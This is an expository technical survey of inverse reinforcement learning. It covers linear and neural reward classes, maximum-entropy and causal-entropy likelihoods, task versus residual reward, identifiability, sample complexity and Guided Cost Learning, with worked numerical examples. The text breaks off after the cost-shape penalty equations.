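# Linear and neural reward models in inverse reinforcement learning, and the split between task reward and residual reward

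## Inverse reinforcement learning and the choice of a reward class

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, which assigns a number to each thing an agent might do in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Writing the reward function is often the hard part. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introductory article in The Gradient, gives the example of driving, where the designer would have to list every behaviour that matters and decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. IRL instead starts from recordings of people driving and infers a reward function that would account for how they drive.

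The problem of inferring a reward from behavior is older than the term "inverse reinforcement learning". *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) recounts that Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function from an optimal controller. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the machine-learning version in 2000.

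Any IRL method searches a set of reward functions, called the reward class, that its designer fixed beforehand. If the class contains only weighted sums of speed and lane position, the method will return one of those sums even if the driver cared about something else.

### Markov decision processes and soft-optimal policies

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent is in a state $s$, picks an action $a$, and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted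 sum of rewards for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$.

In the textbook version the agent maximises this total exactly. That is awkward for inference, because such an agent typically uses one action per state, and its choice jumps rather than shifting smoothly when the reward changes. It is also a poor model of people, since a single slip by a human driver would have probability zero. Most current work therefore assumes a soft-optimal policy, one that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

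$$\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(s_t,a_t)\big]+\lambda\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy $-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely, and the temperature $\lambda>0$ sets the size of the bonus. The solution is a softmax:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q(s,a')/\lambda)},$$

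$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda).$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and behaving soft-optimally afterwards. Soft value iteration starts from any guess for $Q$ and applies the last two equations repeatedly. It converges to the unique solution, and each pass multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$.

If two actions have $Q$-values 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one with probability 0.73 at temperature $\lambda=1$, 0.98 at $\lambda=0.25$ and 0.56 at $\lambda=4$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the agent approaches the standard model, which always picks the action with the highest $Q$-value. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change these probabilities, and neither does multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same factor. Behaviour therefore determines the scale of the reward only relative to the temperature,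 so papers in the field usually assume a known $\lambda$, often 1.

Economists derived the same formula from a different assumption. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent maximises exactly, but each action carries a random shock that only the agent sees. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models give identical choice probabilities when $\lambda=1$ and the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with unit scale and mean zero. An observer therefore cannot tell from states and actions alone whether an agent is randomising or responding to hidden shocks.

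### The inverse problem and its likelihood

In the inverse problem, the observer wants to recover the reward $r$ from recordings of an agent's behaviour. The observer knows the states, the actions and the discount factor, and knows or can estimate the transitions. Cao and colleagues split the problem into two steps. The first is statistical and consists of estimating the policy $\pi$ by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. If every state comes up often enough, this gives $\pi$ to any desired accuracy. The second step is to infer $r$ from $\pi$, and more data of the same kind does not help with it.

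Inferring the reward from behaviour is nearly impossible if we assume the agent is a strict maximiser, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. Under the soft model, a zero reward predicts uniformly random choice if every state offers the same number of actions. A driver who nearly always stops at red lights therefore rules out the zero reward, although many other rewards still fit the driver's behaviour.

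In practice most methods do both jobs at once by maximum likelihood. They choose parameters $\theta$ for a reward $r_\theta$, compute its soft-optimal policy $\pi_\theta$, and score the parameters by how probable that policy makes the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the gradient for $\lambda=1$:

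$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Each step raises the reward for the demonstrator's behavior and lowers the reward for the behavior the current model would produce, until the two changes cancel. The name "maximum entropy" comes from an older derivation for rewards that are weighted sums of features. That derivation picks the most random policy among those that match the demonstrator's average features.

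The gradient above is exact only if the transitions in the recordings occur at their true frequencies, and in a finite sample from a stochastic environment the frequencies will be slightly off. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) compares the likelihood with a closely related objective, min-max IRL, which looks for the reward under which the recorded behaviour comes closest to the best achievable performance. The two objectives agree with unlimited data, and on any sample if the environment is deterministic. On a finite sample from a stochastic environment they differ, and the min-max problem is still convex (it has no local optima to get stuck in), while the likelihood problem in general is not.

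Randomness in the environment caused a worse problem for the first maximum-entropy method, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. In a deterministic environment with $\lambda=1$, the likelihood of a whole trajectory is proportional to $\exp(\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t))$, where discounting makes later actions count for less. In a random environment, multiplying this expression by the transition probabilities does not give the correct likelihood. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with an example adapted from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a long road that always reaches the goal, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and a disaster the other half. The reward is 1 for the goal and −100 for the disaster.

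If each reward is counted once, on arrival, and $\gamma=0.2$, the long road has weight $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$, the lucky shortcut has $\tfrac12e^{1}\approx1.36$, and the disaster has $\tfrac12e^{-100}$, which is negligible. The model therefore gives the lucky shortcut a probability of 53%, although no policy could make it happen more than 50% of the time. With a less extreme discount factor of 0.9, the lucky shortcut still gets 36%. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the fault as assuming an unrealistic degree of control over the dynamics. Making the disaster worse barely changes these probabilities, so inference with this model cannot attribute a cautious driver's detour to the disaster the driver was avoiding.

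Ziebart also proposed the fix, causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the agent's own choices, each conditioned on what the agent could know at that moment. The entropy of the whole trajectory also includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it rewards the agent for seeking out unpredictable places. Maximising causal entropy instead gives the softmax policy above, which averages over next states before taking the exponential. The shortcut is now worth −49.5 and the long road 0.2, so the agent takes the shortcut with probability of roughly $3\times10^{-22}$.

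### Linear and neural reward classes

Write $\mathcal{R}$ for the reward class. A linear reward is a weighted sum of fixed features,

$$r_\theta(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)=\theta_1\phi_1(s,a)+\dots+\theta_d\phi_d(s,a),$$

where each feature $\phi_i$ is a number computed from the state and action, such as speed or distance to an obstacle, and only the weights $\theta$ are learned. A neural reward passes a raw description $x(s,a)$ of the situation through a network. With one hidden layer it reads

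$$r_\theta(s,a)=w^\top\sigma\big(W\,x(s,a)+b\big),\qquad\theta=(w,W,b),$$

with $\sigma$ a fixed nonlinear function. The network learns its own features, in the rows of $W$, along with their weights.

A driver might prefer the right-hand lane only when traffic is light. No weighted sum of "in the right lane" and "traffic density" can represent this preference. A designer who anticipates the interaction can add the product of the two features as a third feature, and the reward remains linear in its weights. A large enough neural network can learn this interaction without the designer specifying it.

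The arguments for linear reward classes are mostly practical. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) adopts a linear class because people can read the weights and because its fitting procedure relies on convex geometry. It follows Ng and Russell in leaving nonlinearity to the features. These features need not be hand-made, since Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theory also covers features from a pretrained network. With a general nonlinear reward, the entropy-matching justification of the likelihood no longer holds, though Gleave and Toyer add that the method still seems to work well in practice.

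### Task reward and residual reward

Agents rarely pursue only the task someone set them. The full reward is then a sum,

$$r(s,a)=r_{\text{task}}(s,a)+r_{\text{res}}(s,a).$$

The task reward represents the specified task, and an observer may know it or have to learn it. The residual reward is what remains after subtracting the task reward from the agent's total reward. It can reflect a preference, a habit, a social norm, or an aim nobody requested.

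*MEReQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses a car on a simulated highway. Its prior policy, already trained for the task, changes lanes freely to maximise progress, while the residual reward favours the right-most lane. In an example with invented numbers, the car comes up behind a slower one and can stay in the right lane for 0.8 units of progress or overtake on the left for 1.0. For a single decision at $\lambda=1$, the car overtakes with probability 0.55 under the task reward alone. Adding a residual of 0.5 for being in the right lane lowers that probability to 0.43. The log-odds of overtaking (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) fall from +0.2 to −0.3, a drop equal to the residual.

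An observer who knows the task reward, or has the prior policy for comparison, can work out that 0.5. Otherwise, they see only the −0.3.

### Three uses of an inferred reward

The least demanding use of a learned reward is to reproduce behaviour in the environment where it was recorded, such as making a helicopter fly the way expert pilots fly it. Any reward whose soft-optimal policy matches the expert's is sufficient. One such reward is always $r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, where $\pi$ is the observed policy. This reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly but contains no information beyond the policy itself. Behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the data by supervised learning, achieves the same result without a reward.

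A reward that fits observed behaviour can still mispredict behaviour in a changed environment. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's critique of econometric models, that people's decision rules shift when policy changes, so rules estimated under the old policy mislead under the new one. Suppose an agent at a junction can turn left to a town worth 2 or right to a dead end worth 0. With $\lambda=1$, it turns left 88% of the time. A reward of 2 for reaching the town fits this behaviour, but so does a reward of −0.13 for turning left and −2.13 for turning right, the logarithms of 0.88 and 0.12. If the two roads are swapped, the town reward predicts that the agent will turn right 88% of the time, while the turning reward predicts that it will still usually turn left, now into the dead end.

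Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". An experiment in *f-IRL* (2020) supports this. A policy trained by imitation to make a simulated ant robot run failed on a disabled ant, while a reward learned from demonstrations let the disabled ant learn to move forward on its two remaining legs. But the claim is about the right reward, and the junction shows that a reward can fit perfectly and still be wrong. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measure transfer by the true value an agent loses when it plans with the inferred reward, in the worst case over a set of environments. Demonstrations from a single environment, however many, leave some directions of the reward undetermined, and the loss can be large in a new environment that depends on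 those directions.

The third use is finding out what an agent wants. A labour economist may want to know workers' preferences between jobs, and a health economist may want to know the unstated trade-off physicians make between risk and benefit. Correct predictions are not enough here, because people interpret the reward itself. For example, we could add to the reward for reaching the town a bonus for every step towards it and a penalty for every step away, in the discounted form known as potential shaping. Gleave and Toyer prove that this leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged under any transition probabilities, provided that the reward may depend on the next state. Both rewards therefore predict behaviour equally well in every such environment, but someone reading the second would conclude that the agent values the approach itself, when it only wants to arrive. *Partial Identifiability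 and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that, for this use, completely removing either the ambiguity in the reward or the errors in the behavioural model is unrealistic outside very narrow domains.

### Classes that are too small and too large

If no reward in the class yields the observed behaviour, the problem is misspecified, and maximum likelihood selects the reward whose predictions come closest. That reward can be badly misleading. Suppose the car from the earlier example, which overtakes 43% of the time, is fitted with a class that contains only multiples of progress. The log-odds of overtaking are −0.3 and the progress difference is 0.2, so the fitted weight is −1.5, which implies that the driver dislikes progress. This error can't be detected from the fit, because the fitted reward reproduces the overtaking rate for that one decision exactly.

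Adding the lane as a second feature brings the true reward into the class, but other rewards in the class fit the first decision equally well. The true reward has a progress weight of 1 and a lane bonus of 0.5, but weights of 0 and 0.3, or 3 and 0.9, also fit. A second situation rules out these alternatives. Behind a very slow truck, the right lane yields only 0.4 units of progress, and the true reward gives overtaking log-odds of +0.1. Only weights of 1 and 0.5 fit both decisions.

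That works because the class assigns the lane the same value in both situations. A network flexible enough to let the lane's value depend on the traffic adds an unknown for each new situation, so it can fit both decisions with any progress weight. For example, both decisions perfectly fit a driver who doesn't care about progress, but likes the right lane behind a slightly slow car and dislikes it behind a truck.

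## Rewards as weighted sums of features

A linear reward model gives each feature a single weight that applies in all situations. This makes a policy's return easy to compute, because the return is the weighted sum of the features' totals over all steps.

### Matching the expert's features

Take the expected discounted total of a linear reward under a policy $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\theta^\top\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\theta^\top\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\theta^\top\mu(\pi).$$

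The weights can be moved outside the expectation because they are the same at every step. The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, meaning the expected discounted total of each feature. Suppose a driver's expected discounted totals are 6 for progress and 3 for time in the right lane. With weights of 1 and 0.5 the return is 7.5, and with weights of −1 and 2 it is 0. Any other policy with totals of 6 and 3 has the same returns under both sets of weights, even if it changes lanes at different moments.

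Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this fact. A learner who matches the expert's feature expectations $\mu_E$ earns the expert's return in that environment, whatever the true weights $\theta^*$ are. An approximate match is nearly as good. If the two vectors are within $\epsilon$ of each other and $\theta^*$ has length at most 1, then

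$$|\theta^{*\top}\mu(\pi)-\theta^{*\top}\mu_E|\le\|\theta^*\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|\le\epsilon.$$

Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. The algorithm stops when the margin falls to $\epsilon$. Some mixture of the collected policies then matches the expert to within $\epsilon$, where a mixture draws one policy at random at the start of each run.

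Suppose a driver's only decision is between two lanes, and the driver picks the right lane 80% of the time. The only feature is 1 for the right lane and 0 for the left. If the algorithm starts from "always left", its first weight is +1, and the optimal policy for that weight is "always right". The driver's average feature value of 0.8 lies between the two policies' values of 0 and 1, so no weight makes the driver better than both policies, and the algorithm stops. Choosing "always right" with probability 0.8 and "always left" otherwise matches the driver exactly, but the algorithm has not measured how strongly the driver prefers the right lane. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee concerns performance and that the algorithm may never recover the true reward.

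They also bound the number of demonstrations. With $d$ features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it suffices to record

$$m\ge\frac{2d}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

trajectories for the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$. For 15 features, $\gamma=0.9$, a tolerated loss of 1 (a tenth of the largest possible return) and 95% confidence, this gives about 19,000 trajectories. The bound is very cautious. In their highway simulator, which used 15 features, a single two-minute demonstration was enough to imitate each of five driving styles, though they judged the imitation by eye and picked the final policies by inspection. The guarantee also assumes that the features cover the true reward, and the possible loss grows with whatever they miss.

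### The maximum-entropy gradient

Many mixtures of policies have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this ambiguity by taking the most random match. For a linear reward in a deterministic environment, the exponential form from the previous section gives a path $\tau$ with feature totals $f(\tau)$ the probability

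$$P_\theta(\tau)=\frac{e^{\theta^\top f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\tau'}e^{\theta^\top f(\tau')}.$$

The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is $\theta^\top\hat\mu_E-\log Z(\theta)$, where $\hat\mu_E$ is the average of the expert's feature totals. Differentiating $\log Z$ gives $\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)f(\tau)$, which is the model's own expected feature total, so

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\hat\mu_E-\mu(\pi_\theta).$$

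The general gradient in the previous section reduces to the same expression, because the derivative of a linear reward with respect to its weights is $\phi$. If the model spends less time in the right lane than the expert, the weight on the right lane goes up. At the maximum, the model's feature totals equal the expert's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to the fitted policy.

The second derivative of the log-likelihood is minus the covariance matrix of the feature totals under the model. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the log-likelihood is concave. In a random environment, $\log Z$ is replaced by the soft-optimal value $J^*(\theta)$, the maximum of $\theta^\top\mu(\pi)$ plus entropy over all policies. For each fixed policy this expression is linear in $\theta$, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so the objective $\theta^\top\hat\mu_E - J^*(\theta)$ is concave.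 Maximizing it is the min-max problem from the previous section with its sign reversed.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the log-likelihood may not be concave when transitions are random, using a two-step environment with two weights and one recorded trajectory. The negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, is 1.29 at weights (2, 4), 1.48 at (−4, 2), and 1.64 halfway between them, at (−1, 3). If the log-likelihood were concave, the midpoint could not be worse than both ends.

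In the lane example, with $\lambda=1$ and weight $\theta$ on the right lane, the model gives the right lane probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and the gradient is $0.8-p$. At $\theta=0$ both lanes are equally likely and the gradient is $0.8-0.5=0.3$. The gradient reaches zero when $p=0.8$, at $\theta=\ln(0.8/0.2)=\ln 4\approx1.39$. Unlike the matching algorithm, this method measures the strength of the preference, because it assumes that the rate of deviations depends on how much reward they lose. If the driver took the right lane every time, the gradient would stay positive at every weight and $\theta$ would grow without limit, so in practice people cap the weights or penalise large ones.

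In longer problems, most of the computation goes into finding $\mu(\pi_\theta)$. Ziebart and colleagues compute it in two passes. The backward pass starts at the end of the horizon and finds the probability of each action in each state. The forward pass starts from the initial state and uses those probabilities to find how often the model visits each state. Multiplying each state's visit count by its features and summing over states gives $\mu(\pi_\theta)$. The whole calculation has to be repeated after every change to the weights.

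### Where the features come from

Ziebart and colleagues chose their features by hand. They had GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles, and a road network of more than 300,000 segments. They described each route by 22 numbers, which were the miles driven on each class of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the count of each kind of turn. Each number had one weight, shared by all the drivers. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, they predicted routes for the other 7,403. The predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one on average, a modest gain over the 72% for a model that picked the fastest route.

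Features are harder to pick by hand when the state is a set of joint angles and velocities. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) starts with every state variable, every square and every product of two different variables, which gives 14 candidate features for a state with four variables. A policy that matches the expert's expected value for every candidate also matches the mean and covariance of the states the expert visits.

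To choose among the candidate features, they fit a smooth density to the visited states and multiply the densities along each trajectory to estimate its probability. Under the maximum-entropy model, a trajectory's log-probability is a weighted sum of its feature totals plus a constant. They therefore score each candidate separately with an F-statistic and keep those whose totals best predict the estimated log-probability. They tested the method on three simulated control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging a two-link arm up to a given height. The table gives the average score over ten test runs, measured with each task's true reward (higher is better).

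| Features in the reward | Pendulum | Pole on cart | Two-link arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.8 | 8.4 | −500.0 |
| Chosen by hand | −214.1 | 92.9 | −500.0 |
| All candidates | −220.8 | 114.7 | −132.3 |
| Selected candidates | −216.8 | 454.9 | −134.6 |
| No inference, trained on the true reward | −157.0 | 500.0 | −73.5 |

Selection made a large difference only for the pole. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or spurious correlations made the full feature set perform worse there, but they did not test this. One weakness of their selection step is that it multiplies densities, which treats successive states as independent. Another is that it scores candidates one at a time, so it can't detect when two carry the same information. The performance scores also compare policies rather than rewards. The true reward for the pole is 1 for every step it stays up, so a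 quadratic reward can produce good balancing without resembling the original.

A third approach constructs features from the expert's policy. No small change to an optimal policy can improve its return, so the derivative of the return with respect to the policy's parameters must be zero. *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, 2017) uses this condition to construct the features. The derivative is linear in the reward, so the rewards that make it zero form a linear space, and a basis for this space serves as the features. The method then picks the reward in this space that most penalises departures from the expert's policy, judged by second derivatives. Metelli (2017) reports in a master's thesis with the same title that policies learned faster from the constructed reward than from the true one. *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*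 (2019) extends the construction to behaviour made up of sub-policies that the designer specifies in advance.

This approach assumes that the expert maximises reward exactly within the available policies. If a driver who takes the right lane 80% of the time could also have taken it 85% of the time, the derivative is zero only when both lanes are worth the same. The driver's choices would then imply indifference under this method, but a preference of 1.39 for the right lane under the maximum-entropy model.

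### How many demonstrations the weights need

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 theorem concerns a fixed set of $d$ features and weights fitted by the min-max method to $n$ independent trajectories. Let $\theta_\star$ be the weights that unlimited data would give, $\hat\theta$ the fitted weights, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $J^*$ at $\theta_\star$. Once $n$ is large enough, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms,

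$$(\hat\theta-\theta_\star)^\top H\,(\hat\theta-\theta_\star)\lesssim\frac{d_\star}{n},$$

plus a term that shrinks as $1/n^2$. The effective dimension $d_\star$ equals $\lambda d$ if the environment is deterministic and the expert really is soft-optimal for a reward in the class. The same rate holds for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the fitted policy's trajectories are from the expert's, after subtracting the smallest divergence the class allows. Earlier guarantees for this kind of excess error shrank only as $1/\sqrt n$. Under those bounds, a tenfold reduction took a hundred times as many demonstrations, whereas under the new one it takes ten times as many.

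For the lane choice, $H=p(1-p)=0.16$ at the fitted weight, and the typical error in the weight is about $1/\sqrt{0.16\,n}$. A hundred observed choices give $1.39\pm0.25$, and ten thousand give $1.39\pm0.025$. The squared error shrinks as $1/n$, so halving the error takes four times the data. In the same favourable case, the large-sample formula gives an average KL divergence of $d/(2n)$ between the expert's behaviour and the model's. With ten features and 500 demonstrations, the divergence is 0.01, so the probability of any event along a trajectory differs between expert and model by at most about 7 percentage points.

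The theorem assumes that $H$ has strictly positive curvature in every direction, so every change in the weights must change the behaviour. A feature that records whether it is raining violates this assumption, because the driver cannot affect the weather and so the feature's weight has no effect on what the driver does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the flat directions are the same at every $\theta$, so they depend on the features and the environment, not on what the expert wants. If some directions are flat, the bounds still hold for the others. As the smallest curvature shrinks, more trajectories are needed before the fast rate applies. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, found a similar dependence when the observer watches an agent that is still learning. Tests for flat directions appear later in this report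 as rank conditions.

In the deterministic case with the right class, no estimator can improve on the rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors. In random environments, $d_\star$ can be larger than $\lambda d$, and it is not known whether any practical algorithm achieves the best possible rate in that setting. The paper contains no experiments.

Behavioural cloning has the same $d/n$ rate when $d$ features suffice to describe the policy directly. Inferring a reward takes less data when the reward is simpler than the policy, as in Abbeel and Ng's 128 by 128 grid. They divided the grid into 64 blocks and gave each block its own reward. A policy with fixed action probabilities in each block never reached the expert's performance, however many demonstrations it was trained on, because the best action varies within a block. Their method, with one reward weight per block, approached the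 expert's performance after a few trajectories.

### Reading the weights

A weight depends on the units of its feature. A weight of 0.36 per metre per second on speed gives the same reward as a weight of 0.1 per kilometre per hour, so the size of a weight doesn't show how much a feature matters. A better guide is the weight multiplied by the amount the feature changes between the options the agent has. Ziebart and colleagues made their weights readable by converting them to seconds of driving, with interstate travel set at 65 miles per hour. In these units, each additional road segment carried a penalty of 1.4 seconds. Units can also affect the fit, because a penalty or cap on large weights acts differently when speed is measured in metres per second than when it is measured in kilometres per hour.

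Correlated features cause more trouble. Suppose the right lane is always 10 km/h slower than the left, and the driver still chooses it 80% of the time. The data fix only the combined effect,

$$\theta_{\text{lane}}-10\,\theta_{\text{speed}}=1.39.$$

Many pairs of lane and speed weights fit equally well, as with the single overtaking decision in the previous section. The pairs (1.39, 0), (0, −0.139) and (2.39, 0.1) all do, so even the sign of the speed weight is undetermined.

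The taxi features overlap exactly in this way. Every mile of road has one type, one speed class and one lane class, so a route's miles add up to the same total whether they are sorted by type or by speed. Adding 1 to every road-type weight and subtracting 1 from every speed weight therefore leaves every route's reward unchanged. This change preserves the difference between two road-type weights but not their ratio.

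A few informative situations can separate correlated features, though less precisely than one would expect from the size of the dataset. Suppose that the two lanes move at the same speed in 100 out of 1,000 choices, and that the driver's true weights are 1.39 for the lane and 0 for speed. Only those 100 choices separate the effect of the lane from that of speed, so the error in the lane weight is about 0.25, the same as it would be without the other 900. The combined effect of lane and speed has a smaller error, about 0.08, from the 900 choices where the speeds differ. The fast-rate bound allows this because it multiplies each error by the curvature in its direction, so errors can be large where the curvature is small.

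Abbeel and Ng's driving weights need to be interpreted with the same caution. One of their demonstrators avoided collisions and preferred the right lane to the middle lane and the middle lane to the left. The reported weights are 0.0318 for the right lane, 0.0078 for the middle and 0.0077 for the left. The order is correct, but the middle and left weights are almost equal, even though the demonstrator spent 20% of the time in the middle lane and 13% in the left. The policy computed from these weights still spent 23% of its time in the middle lane and 9% in the left.

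## Rewards as neural networks, and networks with a linear last layer

Training a neural reward means learning the features and how to combine them at the same time, from a raw description of the state such as the positions of a robot's joints. The likelihood is the same as for a linear reward, but many more rewards fit the same demonstrations, and gradient ascent can get stuck.

### The gradient of a neural reward

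Start with a reward that has a separate adjustable entry $r(s,a)$ for every state and action. This is a linear reward with one feature per entry, equal to 1 when the agent takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. The feature expectations are then visit counts, and the linear gradient from the previous section becomes

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r(s,a)}=\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\theta(s,a).$$

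Here $\rho_E(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, averaged over the demonstrations. $\rho_\theta(s,a)$ is the expected number under the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, with $\lambda=1$. A network computes all the entries from the same parameters $\theta$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\theta(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a).$$

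Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for differentiating a network, computes the last factor, which is the gradient of the reward with respect to $\theta$. If the reward is linear, this factor is the feature vector $\phi(s,a)$, and the full expression reduces to the linear gradient. For a network, the factor depends on $\theta$, so the effective features change with every update.

For the driver who chooses the right lane 80% of the time, the reward can be a network with a single hidden unit, $r=w\max(0,vx)$, where $x$ is 1 for the right lane and 0 for the left. At $w=0.5$ and $v=1$, the right lane has a reward of 0.5 and the model picks it 62% of the time, so the visit difference is $0.80-0.62=0.18$. The derivative of the right lane's reward is 1 with respect to $w$ and 0.5 with respect to $v$. Multiplying each by the visit difference gives the two components of the gradient, 0.18 and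 0.09.

The likelihood is not concave even for this network. Any positive $w$ and $v$ whose product is 1.39 fit the driver exactly, including (4, 0.35) and (0.35, 4). Halfway between those two points, at about (2.17, 2.17), the model picks the right lane 99% of the time. If $v$ starts negative, the unit outputs zero for both lanes and both derivatives are zero, so gradient ascent never changes the weights and the model stays at 50%.

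Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on this gradient for rewards that depend only on the state. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Run the network on every state to get a map of rewards.
2. Compute the model's expected visits to each state, with soft value iteration and a forward pass as for a linear reward.
3. Subtract these from the expert's visit counts.
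4. Backpropagate the difference through the network, add a term that pulls the weights towards zero, and update the weights.

They tested it on small grid worlds, including one where the reward depends on the distances to coloured objects. The linear model could not capture this reward well. In one version, they withheld the distances and gave the network only the object, if any, in each cell. The network was convolutional, so it computed each cell's reward from the surrounding cells, using the same weights everywhere on the map. With enough demonstrations, it performed almost as well as it had with the distances.

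### Guided Cost Learning

Value iteration and the forward pass both need known transitions and a sweep over every state. Neither is practical for a robot arm with seven joints and continuous torques. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced both with samples. They work with a cost $c_\theta=-r_\theta$ and use the trajectory model of 2008, which is exact only in deterministic environments. The negative log-likelihood of $N$ demonstrations is

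$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N c_\theta(\tau_i)+\log Z,\qquad Z=\int e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}d\tau\approx\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

The $M$ trajectories in the last sum come from a sampling distribution $q$, and dividing by $q(\tau_j)$ corrects for how often $q$ produces each one. The gradient is the usual difference between an expert term and a model term, except that a weighted average over the samples replaces the model's exact visit counts.

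The estimate depends heavily on $q$. Suppose there are 1,000 possible trajectories, one with cost 0 and the rest with cost 10, so that $Z\approx1.05$. A hundred uniform samples miss the zero-cost trajectory 90% of the time. When they do, the estimate is 0.045, too small by a factor of 23. If $q$ is proportional to $e^{-c_\theta}$, every term in the sum equals $Z$, so one sample is enough. But finding that distribution amounts to solving for the soft-optimal policy.

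Finn and colleagues train a cost network and a controller together in rounds. In each round, the robot runs its current controller a few times, and the algorithm adds these trajectories to a pool and updates the cost network on the pool. It then improves the controller slightly under the new cost, limiting how much the controller can change. The samples increasingly concentrate where the current cost is low. The procedure returns both a cost and a controller.

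Sampling can also make the objective fail. If the samples include no demonstrations, a flexible network can lower the cost of the demonstrations without limit while leaving the cost of every sampled trajectory unchanged. The first term then goes to minus infinity while the estimate of $\log Z$ stays the same. Finn and colleagues report that this happened frequently when they trained on small batches. They fixed it by adding the demonstrations to the samples, so that lowering the cost of the demonstrations raises the estimate of $\log Z$ by about the same amount.

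Even with a bounded objective, too many costs fit. The networks in the simulated tasks had between 3,000 and 16,000 parameters, and the demonstrations numbered a few dozen at most. The standard remedy, a penalty on large weights, is a weak constraint here because different weights in a network can have drastically different effects on the cost. Finn and colleagues therefore penalised the shape of the cost along a trajectory. Writing $c_t$ for the cost at step $t$, their two penalties are

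$$\sum_t\big[(c_{t+1}-c_t)-(c_t-c_{t-1})\big]^2\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_t\big[\max(0,\,c_t-c_{t-1}-1)\big]^2.$$

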